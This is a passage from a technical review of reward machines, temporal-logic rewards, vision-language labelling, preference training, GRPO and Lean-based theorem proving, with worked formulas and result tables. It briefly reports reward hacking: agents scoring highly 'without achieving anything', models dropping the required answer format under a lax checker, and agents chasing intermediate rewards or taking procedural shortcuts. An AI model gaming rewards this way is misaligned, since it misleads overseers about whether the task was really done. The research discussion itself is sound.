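| What the model had to write | Correct machines |
|---|---|
| one machine for the whole task, using the expert's propositions | 87 of 120 |
| a small machine for each independent sub-goal, using the expert's propositions | 120 of 120 |
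| the same, using propositions it had chosen itself | 114 of 120 |

Most of the failures in the top row came from tasks such as "open both the drawer and the window", where a single machine has to cover every possible order. The model failed all ten attempts on three such tasks. When it wrote a separate machine for each sub-goal, ordinary software combined them without error. The six failures in the bottom row were malformed machines, such as ones with two possible next states for the same label. A program can catch these before training starts, so they are less dangerous than a valid machine for the wrong task.

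Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3 model could translate descriptions of their four gridworld tasks into reward machines without any examples from the environment. Writing the machine therefore seems close to solved for clear, short instructions. However, the test sentences were more precise than most requests people make. One tells the agent to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order without ever touching a triangle.

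### Detecting the events

ARM-FM's model writes each detector as a Python function. The prompt lists the parts of the simulator that the function may read, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying. The detector for "has the key" checks whether the carried object has the type "key". If the code is right, the labels are exact. The model replaces the programmer, but the approach still depends on the simulator because it only works where a program can look up such facts.

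Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns its detectors from recordings in which every step has a label. Li and colleagues made these recordings in two environments. In GeoGrid, the agent sees a picture of a grid with coloured circles and triangles, and they recorded 5,000 runs of random moves. DrawerWorld has a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. They steered the arm by hand for 350 runs, none involving more than one box. The DrawerWorld propositions cover whether each drawer is open, whether the robot is lifting each box and which box is in which drawer.

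A handwritten labelling function supplied all these labels. The agent never uses that function again, and Li and colleagues note that human annotators could have provided the labels instead. But their experiments show how to learn from few labels, not how to get labels without first writing a detector.

The system also uses the recordings to estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false. It combines these estimates to reward progress towards the next arrow in the machine. For "red or triangle" it takes the larger of the two estimates, and for "red and triangle" the smaller. The rule for "and" can mislead, because an agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to both "red" and "triangle", even if the only red triangle is on the far side of the grid.

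RM-VLM needs fewer labels than Ground-Compose-Reinforce. For each proposition, the vision-language model receives a description of the scene, a yes-or-no question, and two example images, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. It then labels the images in a set of recordings. Parac and Ardon tested this on GeoGrid, MiniWorld-Pickup and OGBench-Scene. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent collects boxes and balls in a 3D room. In OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm handles a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube.

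On GeoGrid, 99.6% of the labels were correct. In the 3D room, 99% of the reported pickups were real, and the model found 97% of all pickups. On the robot scene, overall accuracy fell to 86%. Accuracy was 99% for whether the cube was in the drawer, 75% for whether the drawer was open, and 59% for whether the window was fully open. The window was fully open in 36% of the images, so a detector that always output "no" would have scored 64%.

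The model is also too slow to use during online training, where the agent learns by acting. Labelling the 46,890 recorded GeoGrid steps took roughly 30 hours on a GPU. At that rate, labelling the 10 million steps of an online training run would take about 6,400 hours. Parac and Ardon therefore trained a small, fast classifier on the model's labels and used that instead.

### One belief update, worked through

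Because the labels can be wrong, RM-VLM keeps a probability for each machine state, like the earlier methods for noisy labels. It adds knowledge of which labels are plausible and how often the detector errs. If the detector reports label R, the new probability of machine state u′ is proportional to

Σ b(u) P(L | u) P(R | L).

The sum runs over every pair of old state u and true label L for which L would move the machine from u to u′. P(L | u) is the probability that L is true when the machine is in state u, and P(R | L) is the probability of getting report R when L is true. Software then scales the results to add up to 1.

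Parac and Ardon give an example in which the agent only has to reach a red object on GeoGrid. Six of the 64 cells contain an object: a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. Suppose the detector notices a true proposition 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. If the agent spends 64,000 steps spread evenly over the grid, these are the expected numbers of two possible reports:

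| Agent's true position | Steps | Reports of "red" alone | Reports of "red" and "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty cell | 58,000 | 2,362 | 124 |
| red object | 2,000 | 154 | 699 |
| green or blue object | 4,000 | 2 | 8 |
| Share of reports that come from a red object | | 6% | 84% |

Every object has a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is probably a false alarm. After this report, the agent estimates a 94% probability that it hasn't reached a red object yet. Software that treated the label as correct would have declared the task complete. After a report of "red" and "circle", the agent estimates an 84% probability that it has completed the task.

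The reward is scaled by the same probabilities. If reaching red earns a reward of 1, the agent gets 0.06 after the doubtful report and 0.84 after the convincing one. Like the earlier methods, this method treats every step as new evidence, so a persistent visual error can still raise the belief in success step by step.

To see how much this helps, Parac and Ardon randomly flipped correct GeoGrid labels in a task where the agent must visit all six objects, reaching red before blue and blue before green. With 2% of the labels flipped, agents that trusted every label succeeded 55% of the time, and agents with RM-VLM's update succeeded 79% of the time. Agents with an older belief update, which lacks the knowledge about plausible labels, never succeeded. With 5% flipped, RM-VLM's agents succeeded 52% of the time, but this fell to 0% when the assumed error rate was twice the real one. The assumed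 error rates must therefore be roughly right, and measuring them requires some recordings with correct labels.

The test in the robot scene uses the vision-language model's own mistakes. The table shows success rates on the same four tasks for different ways of treating the labels.

| Task | Labels trusted | Older belief update | RM-VLM's update | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
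| close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The 98% for opening the drawer and window is surprising given how poor the detector for "window open" is. This is probably partly because the window must be unlocked first, and the model recognised the lock's state 97% of the time. RM-VLM's machines include "unlocked" as a separate stage, so a false report of an open window can't complete the task while the window is locked. The agents in the two columns to the left had machines without these stages, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the belief update.

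The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. A different algorithm reached 92% on the closing and locking task with the same imperfect labels, but did worse than the original on both cube tasks.

### How well the agents learned

ARM-FM succeeds most clearly in environments where reward is rare. On three MiniGrid tasks that need long plans, a deep Q-network with the generated machine earned nearly the maximum reward. A plain deep Q-network, a deep Q-network with a curiosity bonus, and a language model choosing the actions all made no progress. In Craftium, the Minecraft-like world, an agent had to find wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. PPO with the machine learned the whole sequence, while PPO alone made little progress. CRM had done very poorly with PPO, but ARM-FM doesn't create counterfactual records and only adds the machine's rewards to the environment's.

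None of these competitors received a reward for completing sub-goals. The comparisons therefore show that intermediate rewards help, but other reward code might have helped just as much. A test with up to ten gridworld tasks at once gives better evidence that the machine's stages help. ARM-FM turns the instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key", into a vector that the policy receives with its observation. Agents with both the rewards and the vectors kept a high success rate with ten tasks. Agents with only the rewards struggled because they couldn't tell which stage they were in, and those with only the vectors soon failed.

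These vectors also let an agent reuse what it has learned. In two demonstrations, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third task that combined familiar sub-goals, without further training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues averaged their main results over only three runs per method.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce did well with very little data. In DrawerWorld, it learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn with a perfect score, although no recording showed the robot handling more than one box. It held up the red box for an average of about 1,538 steps per episode, compared with 736 in the best recording. It was less reliable at finding and lifting the green box, which could be in a closed drawer, with an average score of 0.61 out of 1.

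These results depended on rewarding the robot for getting closer to the next event. When Li and colleagues rewarded only completed transitions in the machine, every DrawerWorld score fell to zero, even with a correct machine and accurate detectors, because a robot moving at random almost never picks up a box.

Parac and Ardon trained most of their agents offline, from fixed recordings. Success rates were 95–100% on GeoGrid, 53–98% on the robot scene and 56–93% in the 3D room. They also trained agents online on GeoGrid, where RM-VLM matched Ground-Compose-Reinforce even though its labels came from a vision-language model rather than the simulator. But experts wrote the propositions, machines and label probabilities that all these agents used. The language model's versions usually matched the experts', so using them would probably have changed little, but the paper has no complete run from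 an English sentence to a trained policy.

### What each system still needs

| | ARM-FM | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the simulator's internal state | yes, for the detection code | only if code supplies the training labels | only if code supplies the calibration labels |
| Labelled data | none | a label for every proposition at every recorded step | some correctly labelled recordings to measure error rates, and two example images per proposition |
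| Text for each new environment | objects, mission and programming interface | none if a person writes the machine | scene description, physical rules and a question for each proposition |
| Detector during online training | generated Python code | trained neural network | small classifier trained on the model's labels |
| Training for a new task | needed unless the sub-goals are familiar | needed | needed |

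Some of the manual work has moved from code into prompts. For the robot scene, the prompts describe where the drawer and window are, what a red handle means and which actions must come before others. The lists of "physical constraints" for GeoGrid and the 3D room also include advice on how to draw the machine, and one list specifies which pickups should lead to failure when a task has a strict order. Writing these notes takes less programming skill than writing a labelling function, but the writer still has to know the environment well and anticipate the model's mistakes.

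### Whether the domains have grown

Although vocabularies have become easier to build, the work has so far stayed in small domains. All the experiments above took place in simulators, and several used gridworlds. Each of RM-VLM's three environments has just five propositions. The robot scenes and the Minecraft-like world are visually richer than the office grid, but researchers had used reward machines and temporal logic with simulated robots before these systems existed.

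It is too early to rule out the event vocabulary as the obstacle. All three systems are recent, and none provides a detector that needs little compute and is dependable everywhere. The vision-language model made almost no mistakes on GeoGrid, but that is a simple drawing that a few lines of code could have labeled. It did worst on the robot scene, which comes closest to the settings where people can't write such code. ARM-FM's detectors are exact and need little compute, but they work only in software that already exposes the facts they need.

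A new environment also requires data collection and training, which would be necessary even with perfect detectors. Ground-Compose-Reinforce needed 350 runs with a person steering the robot, and RM-VLM's recordings for the robot scene contain a million steps. Every new task then takes another training run. Data collection and training would both take much more effort on a physical robot.

### What the machine adds to direct scoring

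If a vision-language model can judge images, a user could skip the reward machine and have the model score the whole task. Parac and Ardon tested two ways of doing this. In Generative Value Learning (GVL), the model receives the images from a run in random order and estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each. In success detection, it receives them in the correct order and identifies the first image in which the task is finished. A third alternative, behaviour cloning, uses no reward and imitates the recordings.

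| Environment | Behaviour cloning | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 0–34% | 0–31% | 0–15% | 95–100% |
| Robot scene | 1–60% | 2–63% | 0–73% | 53–98% |
| 3D room | 15–37% | 15–38% | 18–44% | 56–93% |

The ranges cover four tasks per environment, and RM-VLM had the highest score on all 12. Direct scoring was often no better than imitation.

Parac and Ardon traced part of the gap to memory. Using perfect runs of the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", they measured how well GVL's scores matched the true order of the images, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was only 0.54 with the standard GeoGrid images, which don't show which objects the agent has already visited. When visited objects turned yellow, it rose to 0.88. When the researchers split each run at the triangle and scored the two parts separately, as a reward machine would, it rose to 0.99.

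Splitting the question made much less difference when the task didn't depend on earlier events. For "reach a red object or a triangle", GVL scored 0.93 with one question and 0.94 with two. This suggests that the machine helps mainly by recording what has happened.

GVL is a weak baseline in this respect because it deliberately hides the order of the images. It hides the order because models tend to give later images higher scores whether or not the agent has made progress. The problem isn't limited to GVL, since success detection has access to the order and still reached only 14% on GeoGrid's fixed sequence of three triangles.

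Memory can't explain every result. The current image shows whether the cube is in the drawer, yet success detection led to a 2% success rate on that task and GVL to 6%. Agents that relied on RM-VLM's labels and used the simpler machine reached 84%. That machine presumably does little except register when the cube enters the drawer, so most of the advantage must come from something else. RM-VLM uses a narrow question about each proposition, along with example images, and a direct method could do the same. Better questions may therefore matter more than a formal language for tasks like this one.

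The other two papers also found direct rewards unreliable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021, to reward images that resembled a description of the finished MiniGrid task, but their agents made no progress. They suspect that CLIP performs poorly on such abstract images. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each whole task from the same recordings that Ground-Compose-Reinforce used. On GeoGrid, the network predicted almost no reward for most runs, probably because so few recordings showed a completed task. In DrawerWorld, agents learned to earn high scores from the network without achieving anything.

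Scoring progress between events adds little once a reward machine is in place. Parac and Ardon combined RM-VLM with GVL's estimates of progress towards the next event. This sometimes sped up early learning, but it barely changed the final success rates and roughly doubled the resources needed for labelling. A stronger vision-language model could narrow the gap between direct scoring and RM-VLM if it could follow a long run and remember which steps were complete. Parac and Ardon used a single 31-billion-parameter model for all of these comparisons, so their results do not show how quickly direct scoring improves with stronger models.

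## Language-model training: preference feedback and checkable answers

ARM-FM and RM-VLM used language models to help reward other agents. When the language model itself is being trained, its reward usually comes from preference feedback or from a program that checks its answers. A formula over steps may have no role in either kind of reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3, is the classic case of training with preference feedback. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, a different goal from following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking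 of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. The training relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, a method from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

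P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose the network gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training pushes A's score down relative to B's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. OpenAI therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average.

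The language model was then trained on about 31,000 further prompts. Its reward was the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors. In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues train their model in what they call a "bandit" environment, where each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward, so a reward machine would have no stages to track.

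### Tactful replies and test runs

Most of the prompts in the comparison data asked for open-ended writing, with generation and brainstorming making up about 57% of the total. One of the researchers' illustrative prompts asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. LTL can express that plot as F(beach ∧ F(seal ∧ F home)), and a present-day language model could probably detect the three events. But a dull three-sentence story would satisfy the formula as well as a good one, so raters would still have to judge which of two stories with the right plot is better.

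A formula is even less useful when the task is to write a helpful, tactful reply. Someone could declare a proposition "tactful" and write F tactful, but the meaning of the task would then depend entirely on the detector that decides which replies are tactful. To build that detector, the designer would have to collect human judgements of example replies, much as OpenAI did. Raters can make these judgements without a definition of tact, just as a person can see that one letter of condolence is kinder than another without being able to write a rule that would also sort the next pair.

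The contractors' judgements are noisy. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, or 70% for contractors whose rankings were not in its training data. A temporal formula over such labels would inherit that noise.

"Run the tests before committing" is the opposite kind of instruction. A coding agent works through tool calls, which are commands that outside software executes, and the log records each one by name. The rule is ¬commit U test. If a test run should count only until the next change to the code, the rule becomes G(edit → (¬commit U test)). Preference feedback on the finished code handles this instruction badly, because an agent that skipped the tests may produce the same code as one that ran them. A rater would have to read the log, which a program can do more efficiently.

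How poorly formal task languages fit language-model training depends on the task. In 2022, people using OpenAI's models mostly wanted text that raters could recognise as good but couldn't define exact criteria for. A minority of requests contained exact conditions, such as a limit of two paragraphs, but a program can check those on the finished text without temporal logic.

### Programs that check answers

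Programmed rewards returned to prominence when researchers began training language models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, trained with two rule-based rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known answer, or whether submitted code passes test cases. The format reward depends on whether the model has put its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

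The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose four are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn 0. Subtracting the mean reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a correct answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

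DeepSeek-AI chose fixed rules over a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because neural reward models were open to reward hacking, where the learner finds outputs that score well without being good. The company wanted to check results precisely, but it deliberately placed no constraints on how the model reasoned because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Formal task languages are also exact, but a reward machine mainly specifies the steps towards a result, and DeepSeek-AI wanted to specify those as little as possible.

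If each step is a whole answer, both of R1-Zero's rewards depend only on the latest step, and a reward machine with one state can express them. If each step is a token, the format rule depends on order, because the reasoning must open and close before the answer begins. A reward machine with a few states could track this, but a pattern match on the finished text gives the same reward with less work.

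DeepSeek-AI still used preference feedback to train the final R1 model. It kept the rules for reasoning and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers rated by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-AI used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

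Programs can check more than numbers and code. For example, they can verify each step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. Exact rules still need careful wording. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a checker that looked for a boxed answer but accepted the last number in the text if it found no box. Their models gradually stopped boxing their answers during training. A stricter checker fixed this without lowering accuracy.

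Recent work on agents mostly extends the same approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents, applied to a complete run of tool calls instead of a single answer. *ResT* (2025) reports that most methods for tool use give one reward after the last call. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) uses a typical formula. The agent receives 1 for success or −1 for failure, 0.1 for each valid turn with a tool call up to a maximum of 1, and 0.1 for correct formatting. The order of the calls doesn't affect the reward. If both are correctly formatted, a successful run with two such turns earns 1.3 and a failed run with ten earns 0.1.

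These published research methods still usually check the result at the end. Large companies may use other rewards for their newest models.

### Memory in the context

A language model also seems to need a reward machine less than the office robot did, because it can read its own history. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to parts of an answer, defines a reasoning model's state as the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. Any rule about the order of events in the text is Markovian in that state. Unlike the robot's position, a coding agent's context (its input text) normally shows what has already happened, such as whether the agent has run the tests.

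This also removes much of what made reward machines efficient. CRM could reuse a step made without coffee as if the robot had coffee, because the robot's position and the machine's state were separate. They are no longer separate if the context includes the full log, since a record that combines the state "tests already run" with a log containing no test run describes an impossible situation. CRM also did very poorly with PPO, which is an on-policy method like GRPO.

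But an agent given a record of the past may not use it. Krug and Neider's deep Q-network received the last 100 states and still failed in the continuous office. Language models have far better access to their histories, yet they often break rules about order. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models workflows of simple arithmetic tools and added every call and result to the context. The models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of those checks.

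Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when following the procedure becomes laborious, for instance by sending several calls at once that should come one after another. If so, forgetting is probably not the main reason they depart from the procedure. Extra memory would not stop a model from taking these shortcuts, but a reward that depends on the order of the calls might. A language model may not need a machine to tell it which stage it has reached, as the memory argument holds, but training may still have to take the stages into account.

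The log can also be incomplete. If a colleague changes a file after the agent has tested it, the context still shows a successful test. Zhang proves that when part of the environment is hidden like this, text histories and outcomes alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. A reward machine that reads only the agent's log also misses such changes, so the remedy is to record more events.

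Some researchers have returned to using an explicit state. *From History to State* (2026) gives language-model agents a short block of tracked information about their progress. It bases rewards on changes in that block, with a bonus for completing a sub-goal, a penalty for undoing progress and a small penalty for each step. A language model drafts the rules, a person checks them, and ordinary code applies them during training. This method functions much like a reward machine, and its division of labour resembles ARM-FM's.

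### Credit for the steps in between

The case for intermediate rewards is stronger for longer tasks. According to Zhang, agents commonly take between 10 and more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong call on the third turn, a single final reward penalises the dozens of sensible calls that follow as much as the mistake itself. A reward machine could register the mistake when it happened.

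Researchers have devised many other ways of supplying this information. Zhang's survey, which runs to the end of July 2026, covers 56 methods designed mainly to assign credit. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) rewards milestones, because the result of a run may come only after dozens of exchanges. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives failed runs partial credit if their code resembles the code in successful runs. Researchers clearly want intermediate credit, so a lack of need does not explain why most of this work doesn't use temporal formulas.

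One possible explanation is that intermediate rewards often disappoint. Singh and colleagues tested a method that cuts each answer to a maths problem into six parts and estimates how much each part raised the chance of success. It does this by having the model continue the answer several times from each cut. With four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens the model generated.

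| Comparison with final-answer reward alone | Accuracy with intermediate rewards |
|---|---|
| same number of training updates | 1.5 points higher |
| same training time | 7.8 points lower |
| same number of generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

These figures are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The elaborate method did worse largely because its estimates required extra continuations. For the same number of tokens, it made 50 updates and the simple method made 584. A temporal rule over a log of tool calls needs no extra continuations, so this result is evidence against estimates that use many tokens but provides little evidence about such rules. The test also used single answers to maths problems, which are much shorter than most agent runs.

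More generally, the model may learn to collect the intermediate rewards for their own sake. *RSPO* (2026) reports that such rewards speed up learning but can divert an agent from the task. It uses them for exploration and bases the final updates on the reward for success. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), adding rewards for prediction cut one agent's score in a simulated web shop from about 60% to 1%.

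GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four runs all fail and receive small extra rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, their advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the rewards had been 0, 10, 20 and 30. In the web shop, a version that only subtracted the mean brought the score back to 59%. This suggests that the scaling is a cause, although each of these figures comes from a single training run.

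The reward shaping that Toro Icarte and colleagues used was designed to avoid such distortions, but it has no effect in this form of GRPO. Their shaping rewards add up to the same total on every run, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. To benefit from shaping, the algorithm would have to give different credit to different steps within a run. A user can attach a reward machine to standard GRPO, but the algorithm loses much of the information about individual steps when it adds up the rewards.

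### A model checker in place of the rater

Formal rules can also enter training through preference feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one behind the 2021 theorem) replaced the human rater with a model checker. A model checker is a program that tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. They applied it to driving instructions from Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

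For the task "turn right at the traffic light", the language model wrote a list of steps in plain English, then rephrased them using a fixed vocabulary of ten propositions, such as "car from left", and four actions. Software turned the steps into a finite-state controller and combined it with a hand-built model of how the lights, cars and pedestrians at the junction could change. A model checker tested the combination against 15 rules, including G(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight).

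Under the original instructions, the controller checked for cars from the left and then for pedestrians. If the light turned red and a car appeared during the pedestrian check, the controller turned right without looking for cars again. The researchers argue that a person reading the instructions would be unlikely to notice this failure.

Whenever two sets of instructions for the same task satisfied different numbers of rules, the set that satisfied more became the preferred answer. The researchers trained the language model on about 3,000 such pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The share of rules that the model's instructions satisfied rose from 60% to 90%. In a driving simulator, the controllers also obeyed each of the five reported rules more often than before.

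This shows that preference training can use temporal logic, provided that the logic is used to compare responses. But counting satisfied rules is a crude measure of quality. A car that stops permanently satisfies all of Yang and colleagues' five example rules, though it may violate some of the other ten. The method also requires the same kind of manual work as the gridworld experiments, including creating a vocabulary, a set of rules and a model of the junction. The researchers expected some overfitting to driving and accepted it because they wanted a specialised model.

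Later papers have varied this method. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) gets its preference pairs from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. However, PDDL is a language for describing planning problems, not a temporal logic. *LAD-VF* (2025) uses the results of formal verification to improve the prompt instead of the model's weights, partly because fine-tuning on such feedback takes more data.

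### Temporal logic as the reward itself

Eight searches of a large preprint collection found only one clear case from 2025 or 2026 of training a language-model agent directly on a temporal-logic reward, AgentLTL, though others may exist. More of the recent work applies temporal-logic rules after training. *MENTOR* (2026), for example, checks an agent's tool calls against LTL requirements while the agent runs.

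Elkoussy and Perez's language extends LTL over finite traces with variables for data such as file names. The formula G(search → F cite) means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight. If an agent breaks one rule of weight 1 and the weights add up to 4, it scores 0.75.

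They used this score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 examples with GRPO. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correctness of the answer, and a quarter from the similarity between the agent's calls and a reference solution. An agent with a compliance score of 0.75, a correct answer and one missing call would receive 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.25 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.72.

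| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar patterns with new values | 0.56 | 0.85 | 5% | 68% |
| two patterns kept out of training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 8% | 46% |
| familiar patterns with new tool names | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23% | 62% |
| full benchmark of longer tasks | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13% | 57% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9, because the trained model no longer cycled through the tools without making progress. The gains on unfamiliar patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned something about following procedures in general. It still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

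These are large improvements, but the table compares the trained model with the untrained one, so it cannot show how much the temporal rules contributed. The reward for correct answers and the reference solutions would also have taught the model a good deal. A comparison with a model trained on correct answers alone, for the same computing time, would be more informative. The experiment also covers just one small model and artificial arithmetic tools.

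Elkoussy and Perez call the score a dense reward because an agent can earn part of it by obeying some of the rules, but it arrives only when the run is over. Standard GRPO then gives every token in the run the same credit, including the tokens of the call that broke a rule, even though the formula can identify that call.

The event vocabulary was much less of an obstacle than it had been for robots, because every tool call has a name and leaves a record. Writing the rules was also easy, since software derived them from reference solutions. Most real workplaces have no such solutions, and Elkoussy and Perez expect that experts would have to write the rules by hand. A team that can check the final result with a few lines of code has little reason to do that work unless the procedure itself matters, as when a medical assistant must check for dangerous drug interactions before it recommends a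 treatment.

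## Lean: a formal language that deep learning did adopt

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. It comes from interactive theorem proving, a field with its own tools and specialists, and it is much harder to learn than the handful of operators in LTL. Large AI laboratories adopted it anyway, which suggests that separation between research communities is not enough to keep a formal language out of deep learning.

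### From proof checker to reward

A user can prove in Lean that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" with two commands, called tactics. The tactic "intro P Q h" names the statements and the assumption, and "simp [h]" simplifies the goal until nothing is left to prove. After each tactic, Lean displays the tactic state, which lists the known facts and remaining goals. Lean's trusted core, the kernel, then checks the complete proof.

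Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, turned this process into a learning environment for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system. The state is the tactic state, an action is a tactic written as text, and every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. The proof above has a return of −2. If a tactic splits the goal into independent parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, if one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the return is −1 − 5 = −6, although the proof contains nine tactics. This encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

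These rewards are Markovian. The tactic state already shows which goals remain open, so AlphaProof needs no separate machine state to track its progress.

AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters to propose tactics and estimate how many steps remain. A search program tries the proposals in Lean, discards the invalid ones and explores the most promising branches. The network then trains on the tactics from attempts that Lean confirms as successful, leaving out the failed attempts.

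Other provers usually have a simpler reward. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), it is typically a yes-or-no signal on the completed proof, much like the unit tests used to train coding models. Lean's error messages can also show where a proof goes wrong, and a system called APOLLO uses them to find the faulty part and repair only that. Unlike the estimates of intermediate steps that Singh and colleagues tested, these messages require no extra text from the model.

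### Eighty million problems

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned from 300,000 pairs of tactic states and tactics in Mathlib, a shared library of human-written Lean mathematics. Reinforcement learning required far more problems, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The model turned about a million problems in ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

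Many translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator produced a correct statement for 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems. These errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips), and the main reinforcement learning took another 80,000. A single chip would have needed about 490 years to do both. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem and trained on them before trying again. The table shows the share of problems it solved with different amounts of computing per problem.

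| System and computing per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Undergraduate Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the strongest earlier system listed | 88.9% | not reported | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days, trained on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

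The high-school scores come from slightly different versions of the test, so the small gap in that column means little. The gap on the Putnam problems is too large to explain this way.

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five human contestants had solved, after two to three days of computing on each. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold.

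Progress since then has been fast. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a September 2026 leaderboard for PutnamBench, the public collection from which DeepMind took its Putnam problems. Five systems have reportedly solved all 672 problems in Lean. Four are listed as "with answers", which probably means that they were given any required answer and only had to prove it. The fifth, Midas Prover, reportedly solved every problem without that help.

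The developers reported these scores themselves, and the scores do not measure how much of the progress came from training against the proof checker. General-purpose models have also improved and can now use Lean, which once required a specially trained network. One of the five systems uses DeepSeek V4, and another recent prover, Numina-Lean-Agent, connects the coding agent Claude Code to Lean.

### What Lean had that temporal logic lacked

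Lean users share definitions through the Mathlib library, so once someone has added the definition of a prime number, anybody can use it in later problems. DeepMind wrote some definitions, tactics and about 100 elementary theorems that AlphaProof needed, and many of these are now part of Mathlib. A labelling function, by contrast, usually works in only one environment.

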